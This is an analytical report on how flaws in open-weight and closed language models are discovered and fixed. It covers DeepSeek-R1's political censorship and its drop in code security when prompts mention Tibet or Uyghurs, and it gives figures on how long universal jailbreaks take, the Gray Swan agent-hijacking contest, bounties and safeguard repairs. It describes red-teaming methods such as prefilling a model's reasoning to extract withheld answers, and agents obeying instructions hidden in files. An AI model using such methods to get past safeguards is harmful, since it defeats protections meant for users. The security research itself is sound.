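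Choosing the strongest model to audit makes sense if the worry is a dangerous capability, but it is less useful for finding flaws that affect ordinary users, who may be running something else. CAISI noted that a month after release, K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. A popular smaller model would have been a better subject if the aim had been to protect as many users as possible.

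Derivative models get even less safety testing. When the China Unicom team studied the small models distilled from R1, they found that nobody had yet tested their safety comprehensively, even though DeepSeek had published the models itself alongside one of the most talked-about releases in the field. Versions that other people fine-tune and post online get far less attention than these distilled models.

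An audit can also miss the flaw that matters to a particular user. CAISI's reports on K2 Thinking and K3 contain no hijacking results, so a company building an email assistant on either model would have learned nothing from them about its main risk.

### Good scrutiny or too little testing beforehand

Each of these audits found problems, but this is weak evidence for openness. When a flaw shows up in all of 50 tries, the chance *p*, in Raymond's terms, that a single tester notices it is close to 1. Extra testers therefore add almost nothing, and the developer's own staff could have found the flaw quickly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* called R1's harmful answers unsurprising, given that the model had not had extensive safety training.

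An expanded version of DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a safety report with jailbreak test results for R1, both with and without the "risk control system", the filter DeepSeek uses around the model on its official service. So DeepSeek knew that the model and the service differed, and people who downloaded the weights got only the model.

Other Chinese developers have published less. Z.ai reported no results of its own on safeguards or agent security for GLM-5.2. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi complained that Moonshot's launch post had almost nothing about risks, and noted that the company had not submitted K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review. Developers may test more than they publish, and K2.5's perfect score on HarmBench suggests that Moonshot had trained it to handle the usual harmful requests.

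Outsiders tend to find new flaws sooner when a developer has done little testing before release. If two developers publish equally flawed models and one has already found and disclosed the obvious problems, outsiders will need longer to find anything new in that model, and it will look as though they had neglected it. Audits that went beyond standard tests are therefore the best evidence of how well outside scrutiny works. Examples are the discovery that R1 could write jailbreaks for other companies' models and the behavioural audit of K2.5, which each took around three months or less. Cisco took only eleven days with R1, mostly because DeepSeek had done so little to make the model refuse harmful requests.

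## How outsiders found political censorship in Chinese open-weight models

Few flaws in open-weight models have attracted as much outside attention as political censorship in Chinese models. The models refuse some questions about subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, and answer others incompletely or with official slogans. Most of the research concerns DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Journalists reported the obvious cases within a week, but the subtlest effect came out ten months later. Having the weights made a difference in some of these discoveries.

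### What Chinese law asks of chatbots

China's main rules for chatbots are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. According to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that could harm national security or that other laws forbid. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) adds that the rules bar content that could undermine national unity and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. In July 2023 regulators reportedly ordered at least two AI sites to stop operating for not meeting legal requirements.

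A developer can try to comply by training the model to avoid certain subjects, filtering questions and answers on its own servers, or both. Ablove and colleagues argued that training alone can't satisfy the rules, because a model that sometimes invents facts can produce a forbidden statement in reply to a harmless question. A company that regulators could shut down has good reason to add a filter.

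### The first reports

By 27 January, a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. That day, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune's *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that the app would start typing an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete it and suggest another topic. It did the same when asked about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region. The German broadcaster DW found that the Tiananmen answer disappeared in both Chinese and English.

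Meyer also tried a small version that ran on a laptop. It answered questions about Tiananmen, the Uyghurs and China's president, Xi Jinping, but would not say whether Xi had done anything bad. It answered the same question about Donald Trump. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, from Human Rights in China, describes another early user who ran DeepSeek locally and got official propaganda in reply. The two users may have run different models, because DeepSeek had released the full R1, which is far too big for a laptop, together with six smaller models distilled from it, and people called all of them DeepSeek.

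Finding the censorship didn't take much expertise. Michael Caster of Article 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, told Meyer that it was consistent with the censorship in Ernie Bot, an earlier chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Testers therefore knew which questions to try. They couldn't tell from the app whether DeepSeek had built the censorship into R1 or only into the service around it.

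### Filters on the server and censorship in the weights

An answer that appears and then vanishes is evidence of a filter, because the model must have produced the words before something else removed them. In March 2025 Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chat services for this by decrypting the traffic between their own browser and each company's servers. They asked 80 questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and sent each of the 240 prompts five times. DeepSeek's service, which was running its V3 model, blocked 88 of the 240 at least once. Baidu's blocked 186, and Doubao, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, blocked 14.

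The traffic showed when each block happened. A blocked DeepSeek answer ended with a code for the content filter instead of the usual code meaning that the model had finished. About 62% of DeepSeek's blocks came after the answer had begun, often when the user's computer had already received nearly all of the text. "Who is the leader of China?" was usually blocked this way, because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name. Across the five services, only 29 of the 349 questions blocked at this stage were blocked on all five attempts, so a user who asked once could easily have missed the filter.

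Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* describes a similar test with hundreds of questions about labour rights. DeepSeek deleted some of its answers mid-sentence, and the blocking followed the meaning of the text regardless of wording. A list of banned words would therefore often have been wrong about what DeepSeek would block.

All this took only a browser and some skill with network traffic, and it worked equally well on services with closed models. But it couldn't show what a model would do without the filter. When DeepSeek blocked a question before the model started answering, there was no answer to intercept. Outsiders also couldn't rule out that the company's servers were adding hidden instructions to each question. Testing the model by itself meant running it on a machine that DeepSeek didn't control, which required the weights.

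*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, on the same 10,030 politically sensitive questions, chosen because R1 censored them. QwQ clearly refused only 13, although its official chat website was much stricter. Someone using only the websites would have thought the two companies censored in much the same way. Testing the weights showed that Alibaba's censorship was nearly all in its service, while DeepSeek's was also in the model. Naseh and colleagues thought R1 was the first model to censor in this way on a user's own machine.

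Other researchers had already found that R1 could produce much of the content it normally withheld. On 31 January, eleven days after the release, Rager and Bau (2025) showed in *Auditing AI Bias* that the model answered that it did not know about Tiananmen when asked normally. It gave a detailed account of the protests and the crackdown when they supplied the opening words of its reasoning and let it continue. They could also get it to list the subjects it was avoiding. The English list named Taiwanese independence, Tibet and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The Chinese list was more general and covered any misconduct by the government or the Communist Party.

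A list like this doesn't prove how the model was trained, because a language model can invent a plausible account of its own training. Rager and Bau warned that they didn't fully understand how the lists related to the model's behaviour. They praised DeepSeek for publishing a model that outsiders could examine this way, and posted a program that let anyone repeat the experiment.

### Mapping what R1 would not discuss

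Counting refusals is a poor measure of political censorship, because models also refuse questions about China that ask for something dangerous. Naseh and colleagues found a collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, but OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83% of them too. A test built on that collection would have counted ordinary safety training as censorship, and they wanted questions that R1 censored and other companies' models didn't.

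The researchers drew up 96 categories of sensitive subject from the archive of China Digital Times, an organisation that preserves articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these subjects from Twitter and Reddit, and had GPT-4o write others. They threw out every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept the ones that R1 censored, about 10,030 in all.

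When R1 censored an answer, it skipped its usual written reasoning. It then gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the other 2.7%. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come. A stock answer is worse for users than a refusal, because someone who doesn't know the subject may mistake it for a real answer.

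The collection included only prompts that R1 had censored, so Naseh and colleagues needed a second set to compare censorship rates across subjects. They had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each category, 2,880 in all. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign of the late 1950s that led to a catastrophic famine.

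They also translated the original questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. These figures suggest that the training carried over unevenly to languages that DeepSeek had probably paid less attention to. They don't show that censorship is strongest in English, where the rate is 100% only because of how the researchers picked the questions. The researchers saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate censored articles, so a company that tested it only on those tasks would have missed the problem.

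DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, which contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the same prompts. DeepSeek seems to have added most of the censorship while training R1, but the comparison favours V3 because the prompts were chosen from those that R1 censored. The gap might have been smaller on questions that V3 censored.

Each of these tests covered only subjects that the testers had thought of. Another team looked for a way to discover subjects nobody had listed. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, adapted the January technique into an automated search:

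1. The program gets the model to list subjects it should avoid, starting from a vague phrase.
2. It discards any subject that closely resembles one already found.
3. It has the model write six requests about each new subject and then tries them. If the model refuses at least three of the six, the subject counts as forbidden.
4. It picks one of the forbidden subjects at random and uses it to prompt the next list.

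The researchers checked the method on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 kinds of request. The search found 83% of them, only slightly more than the 77% found by asking the model what it refused. The difference was much larger on DeepSeek, where direct questions did not reveal the politically sensitive subjects but the search found refusals on Taiwan, human rights, protests, the Chinese political system and the COVID-19 pandemic, among others. Llama 3.3, an American model, would discuss them.

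Rager and colleagues ran the search on a 70-billion-weight model distilled from R1, not on R1 itself. The two teams disagree about how much censorship the distilled models inherited. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in at most 0.3% of answers from each of the six distilled models, but they used different questions and a different definition of refusal.

The Northeastern team also tested whether the missing reasoning caused the refusals. The reasoning was missing from 96% of the refusals they examined, but it was often missing from short harmless answers too. When they made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three, one of them about types of tea. Skipped reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does little to cause refusals by itself.

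Rager and colleagues noted that the search can find only subjects the model can name, and that, without the training data, it can't distinguish deliberate training from an accident. It also works only where the tester can supply the beginning of the model's reply. Anthropic's programming interface allowed this, unlike OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's, so the team could run the search on Claude 3.5 Haiku without its weights.

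Censorship can also interrupt a task that has little to do with politics. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that was summarising the Northeastern team's research on R1 when its text broke off, followed by a stock refusal in Chinese and an error message. Someone who had asked an agent to summarise a long list of papers might not notice that one summary was incomplete.

### Answers that leave things out or repeat the official line

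Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared R1's reasoning with its final answers. They took 646 subjects from the China Digital Times archive and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. As a comparison, they used 20 subjects unconnected with China, such as the Maui wildfires. Only 12 of the 646 requests (1.9%) produced an error or an empty reply. In another 72 (11.1%), the subject appeared in the reasoning, but the final answer contained none of the words that named it. This never happened with the 20 comparison subjects. R1 left out the subject more often when asked about particular events than about general issues, and the affected answers mostly concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

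Counting words is a crude way to measure omission, because an answer can discuss a subject in other words, or repeat the words and still avoid the question. Qiu and colleagues therefore also fed R1's reasoning to V3 and treated what V3 wrote as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers left out words such as "transparency", "data" and "government" that appeared in V3's, and more often used words such as "innovation" that are common in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. But the two models may just write differently, since two of the most commonly missing words were "dimension" and "core", which don't seem politically sensitive.

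The low refusal rate seems to contradict *R1dacted*, in which R1 censored nearly every direct question. Part of the explanation may be that "please comment on this issue" is less direct than a question, and R1 usually wrote out its reasoning in response. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's own API, so their results reflect both the model's behaviour and anything the company's servers did. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which almost certainly came from a filter. Outsiders can't tell whether the 72 evasive answers came from the model or the servers.

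In its September 2025 report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is closer to misinformation than to refusal, and it matters most to people who use the models to research China. Like CAISI's hijacking result, the figure is a ratio, so it shows which models did worse but not how often they would mislead a user. People had already published many examples of such answers, so the report added a government measurement of a well-known problem.

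*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) is the most recent and smallest of these studies. Ko, who sits in Taiwan's parliament and teaches at National Taiwan University, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English in February 2026. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided phrases that Ko associates with Beijing's position. R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages, and Qwen3 Max also returned errors that suggested a filter. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all of them. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English.

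Ko thought the last result might mean that DeepSeek had trained the model to promote Beijing's views to foreigners, but conceded that this was speculative. The evidence for a difference between languages is weak. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. If language made no difference, a split that lopsided among four questions would still happen 12.5% of the time. Ko's test gave 4.6%, but it uses an approximation that is inaccurate for so few questions. Two other Chinese models did worse in English by one question, and a third, MiniMax M2, did better by one.

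R1's score of zero in both languages is much firmer. But passing required a model to take a side on a disputed question, and some Western models often failed too. Mistral Large 3, from France, passed only four questions in Chinese and three in English. Ko also tested every model through one commercial service, OpenRouter, and acknowledged that copies run locally might behave differently.

### Political words and insecure code

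CrowdStrike's researchers tested whether politically sensitive words would affect R1's work on tasks that had nothing to do with politics. They ran the full 671-billion-weight model themselves so that no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the instruction that precedes them, some with phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They ran each combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers from each model, or 250 for each version of the instruction.

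R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instruction had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when it said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% relative to the starting rate. CrowdStrike described the relative increase as "almost 50%". Both ways of describing the change are legitimate, but the relative increase sounds much worse.

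The two rates probably measure the same thing, since CrowdStrike subtracted one from the other. But it wrote of "vulnerable code" for the 19% and "severe vulnerabilities" for the 27.2%, and if the second figure covers only severe flaws while the first covers all of them, the true rise is larger than 8.2 points. Another AI model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for security, and it agreed with a human checker on 91% of a sample of 85. Scoring mistakes unrelated to the added phrases would have made the gap look smaller than it was, but if the model judged code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet, the gap would have looked larger.

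The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the instruction added an industrial control system at the same time. CrowdStrike's post gives no rate for industrial control systems alone. If that rate was 25%, for example, mentioning Tibet added only about two percentage points.

Eight days later, Tom Uren made a related criticism in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025), a newsletter published on Lawfare. He called the result genuinely concerning but suspected that CrowdStrike "might be cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He pointed out that the 27% applied to one very specific case, and that readers could only guess the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings, which he assumed were lower.

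The numbers partly support that suspicion. CrowdStrike's post says the risk rises "by up to 50%", so the Tibetan industrial system is probably the worst case it found. If the words made no difference, a gap of 8.2 points with 250 answers on each side would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tested 120 altered instructions, and chance alone would make roughly two of them look at least this bad.

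The post partly answers the charge. CrowdStrike wrote that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet produced significantly less secure code, and cautioned that this was an average effect that wouldn't appear every time. It didn't give the rates behind that statement, but it should have them, because the total of 121 instructions fits a design in which each political phrase appeared with 12 different settings. In that case CrowdStrike has 3,000 answers that mention Tibet, and their average would answer Uren far better than any single example.

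Two other results are harder to attribute to selective reporting. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In the cases CrowdStrike described, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program and then refused to write it, whereas in *R1dacted* the model skipped its reasoning when asked direct questions. CrowdStrike could see the plan, and could trace the refusal to the weights because no filter was running.

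CrowdStrike also repeatedly asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community. Every result had severe security flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. One appeared to work as intended but left its administration panel open to anyone. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws. The comparison was small but fairer than the Tibetan example, since both requests were for websites.

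CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had trained R1 to sabotage anyone's code. It suggested that training the model to favour the Communist Party's views had taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, which made it worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers have seen narrow training affect unrelated behaviour in other models, but CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation on R1. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, nevertheless told Politico the research showed that the party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security. Uren thought that went further than the technical findings justified.

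### What each finding needed and how long it took

The table lists the main findings by the date of publication, with the least access that someone would have needed to make each one.

| Finding | Source | Published | Time since R1's release | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app deletes answers about Tiananmen | Meyer | 27 Jan 2025 | 7 days | Chat window |
| R1 can produce facts it declines to give | Rager and Bau | 31 Jan 2025 | 11 days | Control over the model's reasoning |
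| R1 censors without DeepSeek's filters | Naseh and colleagues | May 2025 | 4 months | Weights |
| An automated search lists refused subjects | Rager and colleagues | May 2025 | 4 months | Control over the model's reasoning |
| Answers omit what the reasoning contained | Qiu and colleagues | June 2025 | 5 months | Programming interface |
| Four times as many inaccurate state narratives | CAISI | 30 Sep 2025 | 253 days | Programming interface |
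| Political words go with less secure code | CrowdStrike | 20 Nov 2025 | 304 days | Programming interface, but weights to rule out a filter |
| DeepSeek filters answers as they appear | Ablove and colleagues | Feb 2026 | 13 months | Chat window and its network traffic |
| R1 fails every question about Taiwan | Ko | Feb 2026 | 13 months | Programming interface |

Most of these findings didn't depend on the weights. Even the drop in code security showed up in R1's ordinary answers, so a customer using DeepSeek's API could have noticed it. The weights were essential only for showing that the censorship was in the model itself. That matters to a company deciding whether to run R1 on its own computers, because doing so would avoid the filters on DeepSeek's servers but not the trained-in censorship.

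A fixed copy also probably gives the best answer to a charge of selective reporting, because critics can run their own tests without waiting for the original researchers to release more data. CrowdStrike published the full list of phrases it had added, so anyone who doubts the 27.2% can download the same R1 and measure the rate for Tibet alone.

The dates partly reflect how long researchers took to publish. Ablove and colleagues finished their measurements within eight weeks of R1's release, but presented them at a conference the following February. CrowdStrike's post doesn't say when its researchers first noticed the effect on code, so discovery took at most ten months. By the time the post appeared, DeepSeek had released several newer models.

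It makes sense that outsiders noticed the censorship before the effect on code. Anyone who asked the DeepSeek app about Tiananmen saw the problem on the first or second try. Nobody could see the effect on code in a single answer, because R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time anyway. To reliably detect a rise to 27.2%, a tester needs about 410 answers to prompts that mention Tibet and 410 to prompts that don't. The tester also has to suspect that the word "Tibet" could affect the code R1 writes for an industrial system.

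CrowdStrike remarked that the political biases it studied were fairly easy to anticipate, and therefore to prove. Testers knew what the Chinese government censors, so they knew which words to try. Other models, including Western ones, may respond just as oddly to words that nobody has a reason to suspect. Having many testers would help find those flaws only if one of them happened to try the right word several hundred times and kept count.

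## How quickly flaws are found and fixed in closed models

Journalists exposed R1's censorship within a week, while CrowdStrike took up to ten months to publish its finding about insecure code. Judging whether open weights speed up discovery requires comparing these times with those for closed models. Skilled testers have usually found a jailbreak in a closed model within hours or days, and the developer can then change its filters for every user at once. But the fix often blocks only the reported attack.

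### Who gets to test

Anyone with an account can test a closed model. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can look for attacks itself as well as wait for reports. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. It began keeping all traffic on both for 30 days, which it said would help it catch new jailbreaks, including attacks spread over many requests. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see the requests people send to copies they run themselves.

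Developers also pay for reports. Anthropic's bounties have focused on universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. In May 2025 Anthropic offered researchers from an earlier bounty up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard system. Other testers get early access because they are customers. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 such partners before it released GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026.

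Government institutes have had the deepest access to closed models. When AISI searched for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy guidance. Testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so they could examine the others separately. People who download an open-weight model don't get the developer's monitoring system or the rules behind it.

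Outside testing of closed models depends on the developer's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together on earlier models. Anthropic has since brought in outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with what *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described as "employee-like access". Dario Amodei wants a law to require such arrangements, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Until there is such a law, a company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement.

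### Terms of service and account bans

Most researchers have no special arrangement. The terms of service that Hall and colleagues criticised commonly prohibit attempts to get around safeguards, which looking for a jailbreak requires. A company's monitoring also can't easily distinguish a researcher who sends 500 harmful requests from a person who wants the answers, so the company may ban both. A ban ends the study and may take away a tool the researcher needs for other work. Nobody can count the tests that people abandoned or never started for these reasons.

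A restriction can also distort a test's results without blocking the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 with a policy that covertly limited its use for AI research, then withdrew the policy after researchers and developers objected within hours. Anyone who measured the model's research ability while the limit applied could have got a misleading result with no warning.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and many co-authors, proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend those people's accounts. Since a criminal could claim to be a researcher, the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vet testers, or that outsiders could review appeals against suspensions. The promises would bind only the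 companies that made them. In the same year, the US Library of Congress declined to exempt this kind of AI research from copyright law's ban on circumventing technical protections.

Some developers have opened an approved channel for reporting particular flaws. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such a programme does not help someone who needs to send a closed model thousands of sensitive questions to test whether it is politically slanted.

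### How many hours a jailbreak takes

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the most detailed public figures. The institute's experts tried to build universal jailbreaks that would make leading models answer requests about biological misuse. This took them 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

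AISI tested both systems on the same category of request and aimed for similarly successful attacks. The attack on the earlier system worked on 98% of requests and the attack on the later one on 89%. But the comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the tester broke the earlier system with a vulnerability that was already public and had to invent a new attack for the later one. The 10 minutes spent on the earlier system leave out the time somebody else took to discover the vulnerability, while the seven hours spent on the later one include discovery. Once someone publishes the newer attack, repeating it may take minutes too, unless the developer has blocked it. AISI also kept both systems anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or the two systems came from companies with different standards.

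Three other comparisons put the 40-fold figure in context. In each, AISI recorded the expert time needed for a strong universal jailbreak.

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Developer, both models recent | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Kind of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
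| Access to the weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) | 15 |

In the third comparison, a model that resisted an expert for five hours on biological requests was broken in 10 minutes on another subject, so a single "time to jailbreak" for a model means little. AISI chose a well-defended closed model for the comparison in the last row, so the gap there doesn't show that open-weight models are much weaker than closed models in general. It noted that open-weight models took about as long to break as closed models from less careful developers. According to AISI, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

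The AI Security Institute had not published a second Trends Report by late November 2026, but its tests of individual models provide newer figures. It took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including long tasks for agents, according to The Decoder. It also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card.

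In these tests, a skilled tester could still break a leading developer's safeguards within a working day. This doesn't show that progress stopped after 2025, because the earlier tests concerned biology and these concerned hacking.

Expert hours measure how hard a flaw is to find, but time to discovery also depends on when somebody starts looking. A jailbreak that takes seven hours of expert work might appear on the day of release, or a year later if nobody competent tries. AISI expected novices to take far longer than its own staff, but software may close that gap. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

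### The Gray Swan contest

Many more people took part in the contest that AISI and Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Thousands of participants attacked AI agents built on 22 models, trying to cause any of 44 forbidden behaviours, such as leaking confidential data or obeying instructions hidden in a file. Gray Swan counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29.

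The low success rate gave the models little protection, because attackers could easily try again. Participants broke every model many times on every behaviour. The top five each finished with exactly 924 "unique breaks", which is 44 × 21. Each of them had apparently produced all 44 behaviours on 21 of the models, and might have managed all 22 if two models hadn't joined the contest late. The 62,000 successes fall within only 968 combinations of behaviour and model (44 × 22), so they are not 62,000 separate flaws.

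Failure rates varied more than fourfold between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode failed in 1.47% of chats, and Meta's Llama 3.3 failed in 6.49%. The three models with the highest rates all had open weights, two from Meta and one from Mistral. However, Cohere's Command R, which also has public weights, failed in 3.72% of chats and did better than OpenAI's closed o3-mini. Gray Swan kept seven of the models anonymous at their developers' request, so outsiders cannot calculate averages for all the open and closed models.

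Participants didn't know which model they were attacking and reached them all through the same interface, so public weights can hardly have helped them. The differences in resistance mostly reflect how well each company had prepared its model. AISI's analysis of the contest data found that general ability, as measured by a standard test of scientific knowledge, accounted for only about a tenth of this variation.

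The companies that co-sponsored the contest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, received the full set of attacks so they could rerun them on future models. Outsiders gave closed developers a large collection of working attacks in a month, without anyone publishing weights.

### What the bounties found

Anthropic's bounties have mostly ended without a universal jailbreak. In the first test of its new filters, called constitutional classifiers, Anthropic asked outside participants to find a single method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But Anthropic acknowledged that the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run.

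Anthropic then reduced both problems and opened a revised version to the public for a week in February 2025. Several hundred people tried it, and four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The public seems to have done better than the smaller group of recruited testers, which would support the many-eyes argument on a closed model, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the public attacked a different version of the filter and had different questions to answer. Anthropic thought the revised filter was about as robust as the prototype.

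The bounty on Fable 5 before its June 2026 release produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If each hour of work had the same chance of success and a jailbreak took 330 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be only about 5%. The average was therefore unlikely to be below 330 hours, which is much longer than the six hours AISI needed for GPT-5.5. But AISI's testers are probably better than the average bounty hunter, and Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first attempt. Quartz (2026) reported that thousands of hours of testing by governments and private organisations had also failed to produce a complete universal jailbreak.

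A bounty can also end without a winner even though someone found a flaw and kept it secret. Under the rules, a method that gets the model to answer nine of ten questions wins no prize, though it could help an attacker. 0DIN, which catalogues jailbreaks, tried its existing collection on Fable 5 and found 11 that worked before it had to stop testing. It had counted 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The Fable 5 count would probably have risen with more testing, but the decline suggests real improvement. Still, known attacks can keep working on closed models even though the developer is free to block them.

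Developers and outsiders also disagree about what counts as a flaw. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anyone measuring time to discovery has to decide whose definition to use, and the developer has an interest in a strict one.

### How fast closed developers respond

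The fastest published fix was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In 2025 CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in it and showed that an attacker could combine them with agent hijacking. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of the report. Part of the problem was in the ordinary software around the model, which is quicker to repair than the model's behaviour.

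Among the slower fixes, the one for Fable 5 has the clearest dates. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls the same day, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time. The model returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

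The flaw was therefore found in at most three days and fixed in 19. The 19 days overstate the time spent on engineering, because the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) attributed the model's return to two weeks of negotiations in Washington as well as the filter. They also overstate how long people were at risk, since nobody could use the technique while the model was offline.

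The Amazon researchers' finding may have been fairly minor. Anthropic said that every other model it tried could write the same exploit code, including older Claude models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It called the finding a borderline case within a margin of harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But the US government had thought the report serious enough to act on within hours.

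Anthropic responded partly by proposing a common scale for such disputes. In a draft published after the model's return, Anthropic rated cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 according to four things:

- how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks they work on
- how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain them

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what other tools can do gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe, but the same output today would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would presumably score 0 or close to it, because many weaker models could do the same.

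A shared severity scale for jailbreaks would make open and closed models easier to compare, because a raw list mixes trivial and dangerous ones. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak of its own model would also score lower as open-weight models improve, because the formula counts less harm with each new ability that anyone can download.

### Repairs that failed or cost too much

OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI broke GPT-5.5, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI also reproduced and blocked the specific attacks that AISI reported before GPT-5.6's launch, yet AISI found universal jailbreaks in every testing round and expected further work to uncover similar ones. Blocking each reported attack fixed a real flaw but didn't stop testers from finding others.

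In at least one case, Anthropic went further and redesigned the filter. Its first filters checked a user's question and the model's answer separately, which attackers exploited. The replacement, which Anthropic described in general terms in January 2026, checks the two together. This is harder than blocking one more pattern, but it addresses a whole class of attacks.

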